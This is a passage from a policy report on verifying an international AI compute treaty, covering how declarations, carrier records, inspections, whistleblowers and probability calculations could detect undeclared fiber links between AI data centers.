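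The verifier would have to give carriers a list of declared AI sites so they know which links to report. A carrier that owns only the middle of a route couldn't identify its segment from this list, because neither end is at an AI site. The verifier could therefore issue a number for each declared link and require every contract along the route to include it, with resellers passing it on. A developer hiding a link could still order the middle segment under another description, but the carriers at the two ends would have the site addresses in their records.

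Quarterly reports alone are too slow. A link that opened the day after one report would not be reported until about 90 days later, when a 100-day training run would be nearly over. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the same notice would work for a new link. Carriers would need an exception for emergencies, since they reroute traffic within minutes when an excavator cuts a cable, but they could still report reroutes that last more than a few days.

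### Lit capacity or strands

The threshold for declaring a link could depend on its lit (switched-on) capacity or on the fiber strands a developer controls. The table shows which links from earlier sections operators would have to declare under a 1 Tbps threshold for lit capacity, and which under a rule covering any reserved fiber pair.

| Link between two AI sites | More than 1 Tbps lit? | A reserved fiber pair? |
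|---|---|---|
| 6 Pbps on about 120 pairs | Yes | Yes |
| 65 Tbps on two pairs | Yes | Yes |
| 3.2 Tbps on one reserved pair | Yes | Yes |
| 3.2 Tbps on four channels of a shared pair | Yes | No |
| One 800 Gbps channel on a reserved pair | No | Yes |
| A reserved pair with no equipment yet | No | Yes |
| 32 Gbps on an ordinary connection | No | No |

The strand rule is easier to check because the verifier needs only the carrier's lease to apply it. Under a rule based only on lit capacity, the verifier would depend on the developer to report each upgrade.

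A rule based on fiber strands would not cover the four channels on a shared fiber pair, so operators should have to declare a link if it meets either test. Neither test covers the 32 Gbps connection. The draft treaty's 25 Gbps limit would, but among 50 AI sites it might also cover links between nearly all 1,225 pairs of sites.

The reporting threshold has to be lower for carriers than for site operators. Suppose a developer buys one 800 Gbps channel from each of four carriers. The link totals 3.2 Tbps, but each carrier provides only 800 Gbps of it. If carriers reported every circuit of at least 100 Gbps that ends at an AI site, the verifier could add them up. A developer would then need more than 32 smaller circuits to reach 3.2 Tbps without any carrier reporting one, and that many orders between the same two places would itself be unusual.

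### An example with one missing entry

Suppose the operator of site A declares its links to sites B and C, with 40 channels on each fiber pair, but omits a 65 Tbps link to site D that uses four strands and 82 channels. The carrier and the equipment maker report normally.

| | Site operator | Carrier | Equipment maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to site B | 8 strands, 160 transceivers | 8 strands | |
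| Link to site C | 4 strands, 80 transceivers | 4 strands | |
| Lease to a junction in Chicago | No entry | 4 strands | |
| Spare transceivers | 12 | | |
| Total at site A | 12 strands, 252 transceivers | 16 strands | 334 transceivers delivered |

The carrier's total is four strands higher than the operator's, and the equipment maker's total is 82 transceivers higher. Neither difference proves a link to site D. The four strands might connect to an internet exchange in Chicago, and the transceivers might be in a warehouse. But if a second carrier reports four strands from the same junction to site D, the verifier has a likely path and knows which panels to inspect.

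The two differences also support each other, because 82 is the number of transceivers that a 65 Tbps link needs at each end. Real records would rarely match this closely. The developer might have bought some transceivers years ago or moved them from another site, so the strands are the stronger evidence.

Honest mistakes will cause mismatches too. If 1,000 leases each appear in two declarations and 1% of the entries are wrong, about 20 leases will not match each quarter. The verifier could handle that many by first asking questions about them. Under the draft treaty's procedure for disputes, a country acknowledges a question within 36 hours and answers within five days. Baker and colleagues suggest moving from such questions to focused investigations, and then to more intrusive checks or a temporary pause in computing.

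Matching is much weaker when the developer owns the fiber, because there may be no carrier whose declaration could contradict the developer's. The verifier could require declarations from the contractors who splice and repair the cable and from the owners of any conduit or huts it uses. Baker and colleagues also list financial audits as a supplementary check, which could reveal payments to an undeclared contractor. If the developer does all this work itself, the verifier has to rely on inspecting the site.

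### Experience with other declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest arms control model because it covers ordinary private companies. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities report to their own government, which sends annual declarations to an international organization in The Hague. The thresholds are much higher for less dangerous chemicals, up to 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants.

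Compliance was slow at first. The United States submitted its industry declarations about three years late because it first needed a law and detailed regulations. Importing and exporting countries both declare their trade in the listed chemicals, but their figures have often disagreed, commonly because they used different rules for mixtures or recorded the same shipment in different years. A verifier of fiber links should expect similar mismatches if one carrier counts strands and another counts pairs.

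The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. It extended declarations beyond nuclear material to related research, manufacturing and exports of specialized equipment. Exporting countries report these exports every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm a delivery. This check is much like comparing a transceiver maker's sales with a developer's inventory.

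Preparing a declaration can expose a violation. In 2004, after its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

In an earlier case of a mismatch, North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. As Scher and colleagues note, the IAEA also received intelligence from member states and called for a special inspection. North Korea refused. The comparison had exposed the omission, but the agency still couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing.

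Financial regulators have the most experience with large-scale matching of reports. Since 2014, European Union rules have required both sides of a derivatives trade to report it, normally by the next working day. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Both reports carry the same identification number so that databases can pair them. In the early years many reports failed to pair, often because the parties used different numbers or formats, and the EU later standardized the formats in much more detail. American rules generally require only one side to report, which is cheaper but means regulators can't detect a missing report by finding the other side's unmatched one.

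These systems suggest that a verifier should assign the link numbers itself and test the forms before operators have to file them. They also suggest that a high mismatch rate in the first year would be weak evidence of cheating.

### Cost and trade secrets

The cost for carriers would probably be modest. As an illustration, if 200 carriers each spent 40 hours on every quarterly report, they would spend 32,000 hours a year, or $3.2 million at $100 an hour. The first report would take longer because carriers would have to find every relevant customer. Small carriers with no connection to a listed site could file a one-line statement.

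Political resistance may be harder to overcome than the cost. The FCC has stopped counting customized connections, and the European Commission has moved to stop requiring data centers to report bandwidth. Requiring new declarations from operators would mean reversing that trend.

Carriers would also object that declarations reveal their customers and spare capacity. The draft treaty requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, as the IAEA already does. But the body would also have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so a rival state would see a carrier's filing even though its competitors would not.

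To limit disclosure, each party to a lease could file a digital fingerprint of its entry, a short code that software calculates from the text. Identical entries produce identical fingerprints, so the verifier could match the fingerprints without reading the entries. It would ask to see only the entries that had no match. To stop outsiders from guessing what an entry contained, the two companies would add a secret number from their contract to the text before calculating the code.

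Fingerprints would suit a site's connections to internet providers and offices, but the verifier would still need to read the declarations of links between AI sites to apply the cap. A single typing error would also prevent two fingerprints from matching, and fingerprints would not reveal a lease that both companies left out.

Governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures than these. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Those disclosures came after decades of negotiation, though, and a private company may resist even if its government agrees.

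### Military networks and state-owned carriers

Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that some agreements will have to cover it. The draft treaty allows for less physical access and more automated checks at such sites. A complete exemption for military fiber would leave a serious gap, because a developer with a defense contract could describe almost any link as military.

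As a compromise, operators could declare the number of military strands at a site but not their routes. Inspectors could then check that the strands ended in a separate room with no connection to the AI chips. If a government refused even that, the agreement could treat the site as linked to the same owner's other sites and apply the cap to their combined computing power. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, for example, would together exceed a cap of 800,000 H100-equivalents that each meets alone. This rule would give owners a reason to show that their sites were separate, but a government could reject it during negotiations.

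If a state-owned carrier such as China Telecom files a declaration that matches a Chinese developer's, the match is weak evidence because the same government can direct both companies. The equipment could also come from Chinese suppliers, Huawei and ZTE. Private ownership doesn't guarantee independence either, since governments can order private carriers to keep a link secret.

A foreign verifier would need the right to check for itself. Under the draft treaty, a country could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which would begin within 24 hours of approval. No country would have to accept more than 20 a year. A threshold based on strands has another advantage here, because in 24 hours technicians could easily remove the transceivers from a 65 Tbps link but would struggle to remove the cable and every trace of the connection.

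The draft's weak point is that inspections need consensus on an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested ("challenge") inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. That rule would be much better for finding hidden links, but countries may still not use it. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably in part because making an accusation is politically damaging, and embarrassing if inspectors find nothing.

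### Protection for whistleblowers

People who install and repair fiber can notice a false declaration even when every company's declaration agrees with it. The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who report violations. It would void confidentiality agreements that prevent this and require countries to offer them and their families asylum. Falsifying a declaration counts as a violation, so if operators had to declare their links, a technician who reported an omitted link would also be protected.

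Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, noticed secret fiber work and had documents showing that optical splitters were copying internet traffic into a room controlled by the National Security Agency. He learned of the room in 2003 but didn't go public until 2006, after he had retired. A similar delay would be far too long to catch a 100-day training run in progress.

Employees might report sooner if they had regular contact with inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of their employer's claims and meet the verifier in person at regular intervals. For fiber, a technician could see the declaration for a single panel or hut and say whether it left out any lit strands. The technician wouldn't need to know what the strands were for or where they ended. Most of the workers on Spread's line didn't know this either.

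Baker and colleagues also suggest financial rewards, but Scher and colleagues warn that governments might see these as paying people to betray their country. It is uncertain whether either approach would work. Prominent AI models have had hundreds of listed contributors, but a few loyal technicians might be able to connect four existing fiber strands. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large new route than a small link on existing fiber.

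## Combining the evidence into a probability of detection

No single method would find every undeclared link, so a verifier would use several and hope that at least one succeeds. Calculating the combined chance of detection takes only multiplication, but nobody has measured most of the inputs, and a developer can choose a kind of link that defeats several methods at once.

### The rule and its condition

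If several methods search for the same link, the chance that at least one finds it within a stated time is:

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

Here p1 is the first method's chance of finding the link, p2 is the second's, and so on. Each bracket is one method's chance of missing the link, so multiplying them gives the chance that every method misses it. Two methods that each find half of all links would together find 75%.

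The rule works only if the methods fail independently, meaning that one method is no more likely to miss a link when another has missed it. The Dutch pipeline trial shows that this is hard to confirm. If the satellite and the helicopter failed independently, the overlap between their results implies that together they found 88% of the activity and missed about 21 places. But some jobs were probably too short for either to catch, so they may well have missed more.

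The problem is worse for fiber links because permits, images of digging and searches for new huts all depend on new construction. A developer that leases strands in an existing cable, or pulls a new cable through existing conduit, can eliminate all three signals at once.

Suppose half of all undeclared links need a new trench. Permits reveal 60% of those links, images 50% and huts 40%, but none of the three reveals any of the other links. Averaged over all links, the rates are 30%, 25% and 20%, and the rule gives a combined chance of 58%. The true figure is 44%, because the three methods together find 88% of the trenched links, which are half of the total.

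Independent evidence is easier to get for data centers than for fiber links. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as a layer of independent verification alongside permits and company publications. These images can show a large building even if no one can find its permit, but they can't show two fiber strands in an old cable.

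### Two invented examples

All the probabilities in this table are invented. They represent the chance of finding a link within a year, assuming the verifier can see permit files, carriers' records and the AI sites.

| Method | Link in a new trench | Link on existing fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 0.6 | 0 |
| Images of digging | 0.5 | 0 |
| New amplifier huts | 0.4 | 0 |
| Informants | 0.3 | Left out |
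| Equipment counts | Left out | 0.2 |
| Carrier records | Left out | 0.3 |
| Site inspection | Left out | 0.5 |
| Combined, if independent | 0.92 | 0.72 |

For the new trench, the chance that all four methods miss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.08, which leaves a 92% chance of detection. That is probably too high, because the methods are not independent. An image search works best when a permit shows where to look. If the permit search has failed, the chance of finding the digging in images might be 0.2 instead of 0.5, which would lower the overall chance of detection to 87%. If the other three methods found only links that permits also revealed, it would be 60%, the same as for the permit search alone.

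For existing fiber, the chance of missing the link is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.28, so the combined probability of detection is 72%. Informants would add little if only a few technicians knew about the link. A 5% chance that an informant reveals it would raise the total to 73%.

The result depends heavily on access:

| What the verifier can examine | Chance of finding a link on existing fiber |
|---|---|
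| Equipment counts only | 20% |
| Equipment counts and carrier records | 44% |
| Equipment counts and AI sites | 60% |
| All three | 72% |

Even 20% is a generous estimate for a small link, or for a verifier that can't check serial numbers at the sites. The 72% also assumes that the three sources fail independently, which is unlikely if one government controls both the carrier and the equipment maker.

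### When the developer chooses the route

A developer that wanted to hide a link would look for existing fiber, where the chance of detection is 20% if the verifier has no access to records or sites. Averaging the two examples would overstate the chance of catching that developer. If nine out of ten links needed a new trench, the average would be 85%.

In the weakest case, where a developer uses existing fiber, the right to inspect sites would triple the chance of detection from 20% to 60%. Better satellites would leave that chance unchanged. They might raise the probability that images reveal a new trench from 0.5 to 0.9, but the overall chance of finding the trench would rise only from 92% to 98%.

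Developers can use existing cables only if there are unused strands along the whole route, and few cables are likely to have 120 spare pairs, the number each link needs in Epoch AI's 23-site example. A very large network would therefore be much more likely to require digging than a 65 Tbps link. Sites using low-communication training may need no special link, so none of these probabilities applies to them.

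Nuclear inspectors already plan for the different routes a country could choose. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes "acquisition path analysis", which identifies the technically plausible ways for a country to obtain material for a weapon. The analysis involves no judgment about whether the country intends to use any of them. The agency can then set a target for each step, such as a required detection probability within a given period, and choose inspections to meet it. A fiber verifier could similarly set a minimum detection probability for every kind of link above the threshold, including links on existing fiber.

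The detection probability also determines how much reassurance a verifier gets from finding nothing. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has an undeclared link. If its methods would find such a link 92% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 2%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 17%.

### False alarms among 4,950 pairs

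A country with 100 AI sites has 4,950 pairs of sites. Suppose five pairs have undeclared links, and the verifier screens every pair with a method that finds 90% of such links but also flags 2% of the pairs without one. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the five real links and 99 of the other 4,945 pairs, so about one flag in 23 will correspond to a real link.

Using more methods can make the false alarm problem worse. If the verifier follows up every alarm from four methods, each with an independent 2% false alarm rate, it will have about 384 false flags. Following up every alarm raises the chance of detection, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

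A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. In this example, inspectors visit both sites of every flagged pair. They recognize 90% of the real links and wrongly confirm 1% of the pairs that have no link.

| Stage | Pairs with an undeclared link | Pairs without one | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 | 4,945 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by screening | 4.5 | 99 | 4% |
| Confirmed by inspection | About 4 | 1 | 80% |

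Requiring both stages to detect a link makes a finding more certain, but it lowers the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%. The second stage also has to examine different evidence from the first. If an innocent lease caused the flag, rereading the lease won't clear it, but tracing the strands to the equipment might.

If the 103 flagged pairs were spread evenly, they would involve about 88 of the 100 sites, so the verifier might as well inspect them all. At the earlier estimate that four teams need two working days to test one site's strands, inspecting all 100 sites would take 200 working days.

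The verifier can narrow the search by screening only pairs of sites with the same owner. If five developers each have 20 sites, there are only 950 such pairs. Screening them would produce about 23 flags at roughly 38 sites, assuming that all five undeclared links connect sites with the same owner. The verifier would miss any link between two companies that were secretly training a model together, but more people would have to keep such a project secret.

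The verifier could also require stronger evidence before raising a flag. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability of its statistical tests low, such as at 1%, to limit the false anomalies it has to investigate. In the example, a 1% rate would halve the number of false flags to 49. But a stricter test would also miss more real links, and nobody has the data to estimate how many more.

### Choosing sites at random

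Because an undeclared link has to end at two sites, the verifier can also select sites at random without screening any pairs. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

N is the total number of items, D is the number with something wrong, and β is the accepted chance that the sample includes none of those D items. For one undeclared link among 100 sites, N is 100 and D is 2, because the link connects two sites. The table uses the low, medium and high detection probabilities that the IAEA commonly uses.

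| Chance of selecting at least one end | Sites to visit if there is one link | Sites to visit if five links join ten different sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 3 |
| 50% | 30 | 7 |
| 90% | 69 | 21 |

A widespread violation is therefore much easier to detect than a single undeclared link. After finding one such link, the verifier could inspect more sites, much as the IAEA can calculate a follow-up sample after it finds a defect. Random selection also prevents a developer from predicting which sites inspectors will skip.

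Inspectors who select the right site must also recognize the link. The IAEA distinguishes the selection probability, the chance that inspectors check the right item or look at the right time, from the identification probability, the chance that they recognize what is wrong. If inspectors have a 90% chance of selecting at least one end of the link and a 70% chance of recognizing the link there, their chance of detecting it is about 63%. This assumes that if they would miss the link at one end, they would also miss it at the other.

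Sampling declared sites would not find an undeclared third site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that older IAEA safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The agency now also evaluates all the relevant information it has about a country. To draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it must, among other things, have found no indication of undeclared activities. This conclusion is a judgment about the country as a whole, and the agency doesn't assign it a single probability.

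### How the chance changes over time

If a verifier has the same chance of finding a link every year, the total rises quickly. With a yearly chance h, the chance of finding it within t years is:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^t

A 20% yearly chance of detecting cheating becomes a cumulative chance of 67% after five years and 89% after ten. As Cankaya notes about random sampling, the verifier needs to catch only one instance of cheating.

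A 100-day training run would be over long before then. At a steady 20% a year, the chance of finding the link during the run is 6%. Even at the 72% a year from the example with full access, it is about 29%. A verifier that needs to stop a run in progress therefore needs much more frequent checks than one that only wants to expose cheating eventually.

The formula also assumes that the chance of finding a link is independent from year to year. Suppose the verifier has a 40% yearly chance of finding each of half the undeclared links, and no chance of finding the others, however often it repeats the inspection, because they share fiber pairs with declared traffic. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 20%, but after ten years the verifier will have found only about 50% of the links, rather than the 89% the formula gives.

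Kinds of evidence also differ in how long they last, which the IAEA calls their persistence times. An open trench may last a day or two, a permit file may last decades, and the equipment at the ends may last as long as the link operates. If weekly images have a two in seven chance of showing a stretch of fresh digging, and an analyst recognizes half of the trenches photographed, the detection probability for that stretch is one in seven, and another year of images won't raise it because the trench will have been filled in.

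Links built before an agreement are harder to find. Archived permits and standing huts may still reveal an old trench, but sharp images of the digging may not exist and the workers may have moved on. Using invented values, if permits and huts each had a 0.4 chance of revealing the trench, and images and informants each had a 0.1 chance, the combined chance would be 71%, compared with 92% for a new trench. However, if the agreement gave owners a few months at the start to declare old links without penalty, many would have little reason to hide them.

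A verifier of fiber links would have to keep searching after an agreement began, because a developer could later light strands that were already in the ground. By contrast, *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if an agreement fully controlled the supply of new AI chips, the verifier would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

### Estimates for hidden data centers

The closest published estimates are for hidden data centers, which are much more conspicuous than fiber links. *How to Catch a GPU*, from July 2026, estimates the data center size below which each detection method stops working, but it doesn't combine the methods into one probability.

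Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if the sites are not deliberately concealed. Sites of that size often have distinctive cooling equipment. This estimate is based on a test in which image-recognition software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The study that gives the 10,000-chip figure acknowledges that it depends on this one test. The study concludes that a country actively hiding its sites might be able to conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

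The study also reports that Epoch AI's public catalog of data centers includes sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources, so this share is not a detection rate. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or existing databases, and that many smaller sites could together hold a lot of computing power.

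Epoch AI traced far more of the chips, 15.7 million or 78%, to the companies that own them. It is evidently much easier to find out who bought the equipment than where it is, and the same is probably true of transceivers. Epoch AI expects that further work would leave about a million of the other 4.5 million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A similar limit for transceivers would be almost useless, because the 2,000 unexplained units in the earlier material balance would be enough for twelve 65 Tbps links.

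The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before an agreement and both countries acted competently. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) calls its model of covert projects a best guess and says that many team members had different intuitions.

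In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander reports the group's estimate as 98.5% of existing chips found. That sounds more certain than the original estimate, which is a range with 80% confidence. If the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below the range, there is a one in ten chance that China could hide more than 1.4%.

In Alexander's account, the group also asks what a country could do with the hidden 1.5% and estimates that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A fiber verifier could ask a similar question about undeclared links. Under a per-site cap, an undeclared link between two sites can at most double the computing power available for one training run, while a network of 23 sites could multiply it by 23. The verifier could therefore accept a lower chance of finding a single link than of finding a large network.

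MIRI, the research institute behind the draft treaty discussed in the previous section, is more confident but gives no number. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a developer that trains a model across tens of thousands of small hidden sites. It concludes that chip tracking, whistleblowers and challenge inspections would together make the operation "highly unlikely" to stay secret.

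That conclusion doesn't apply to a link on existing fiber. If each of 10,000 hidden sites had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being exposed by a whistleblower, at least one would almost certainly be exposed. If four technicians connected the strands for a single link, and each had the same independent chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one of them would do so is only about 0.4%.

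Baker and colleagues don't estimate a combined probability for their six "largely independent" layers either. They say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs and interviews would be, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers both likely to work. The invented 0.3 for informants could therefore be far too low or far too high.

### Testing the numbers with planted links

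Some of the inputs have related measurements, but none comes from a search for undeclared fiber links.

| Input | Invented value | Closest measurement | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 0.6 | InterTubes traced routes that carriers had announced | How often a search would find an unannounced route |
| Images | 0.5 | Satellites found 78% to 88% of activity in pipeline studies | How well they detect narrow cable trenches |
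| New huts | 0.4 | None | How many huts analysts would miss or misidentify |
| Informants | 0.3 | None | How many people would know, and whether they would talk |
| Equipment counts | 0.2 | Approximate figures for manufacturers' shipments | How accurately operators count their own equipment |
| Carrier records | 0.3 | The Bell audits found large errors in equipment records | How often records omit strands that are in use |
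| Site inspection | 0.5 | Tests of the instruments on ordinary links | How often inspectors would find a link at a working AI site |
| False alarms | 2% | In one pipeline study, 38% to 52% of alerts were wrong | The rate on routes where nothing has happened |

The best way to improve these figures would be to hide some links and ask people to find them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and adversarial testing for AI verification in general. Fiber would be a relatively cheap place to start, because the organizers could lease unused strands and connect ordinary transceivers without interfering with AI training.

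Suppose several developers volunteered 33 sites, which make 528 pairs. The organizers would first inspect every site to establish which links already existed. They would then secretly set up 20 more links and leave the other pairs as they were. Three teams would search for links for a year, one using only public records and images, another using carriers' records, and a third visiting the sites. None would see the others' results until the end.

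The organizers would record which links each team found, when it found them and how many other pairs it wrongly flagged. Comparing the teams' misses would show whether the methods failed independently. If two teams each missed ten of the 20 links and their failures were independent, they should have about five misses in common. If they both missed the same ten, the second method would have added nothing.

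Testing with 20 planted links would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a team found 14 of them, the measured rate would be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88%. If it found 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 79%. The number of pairs without planted links matters just as much, because the team needs them to estimate the false alarm rate. If that rate were 2%, testing about 500 such pairs would produce about ten false alarms. Testing only 20 would have a two in three chance of producing none, which would make the method look better than it was.

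The organizers should include links of different sizes and have an independent group choose some of the routes the way a developer hiding a link would. If they planted only links that were easy to find, the results would overstate the probability of detection. To test searches for new trenches, they could use commercial routes that carriers had recently built and not yet announced. Digging an 1,100 km trench for the test would cost $58 million at Epoch AI's estimate for burying cable.

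An exercise like this couldn't measure the chance that an informant would come forward, because the staff would know that the work was authorized. It also couldn't show how reliable carriers' records would be if a government ordered companies to falsify them. The organizers could give one team altered records to see whether it noticed, but they would have to guess how thoroughly a real government would falsify them.
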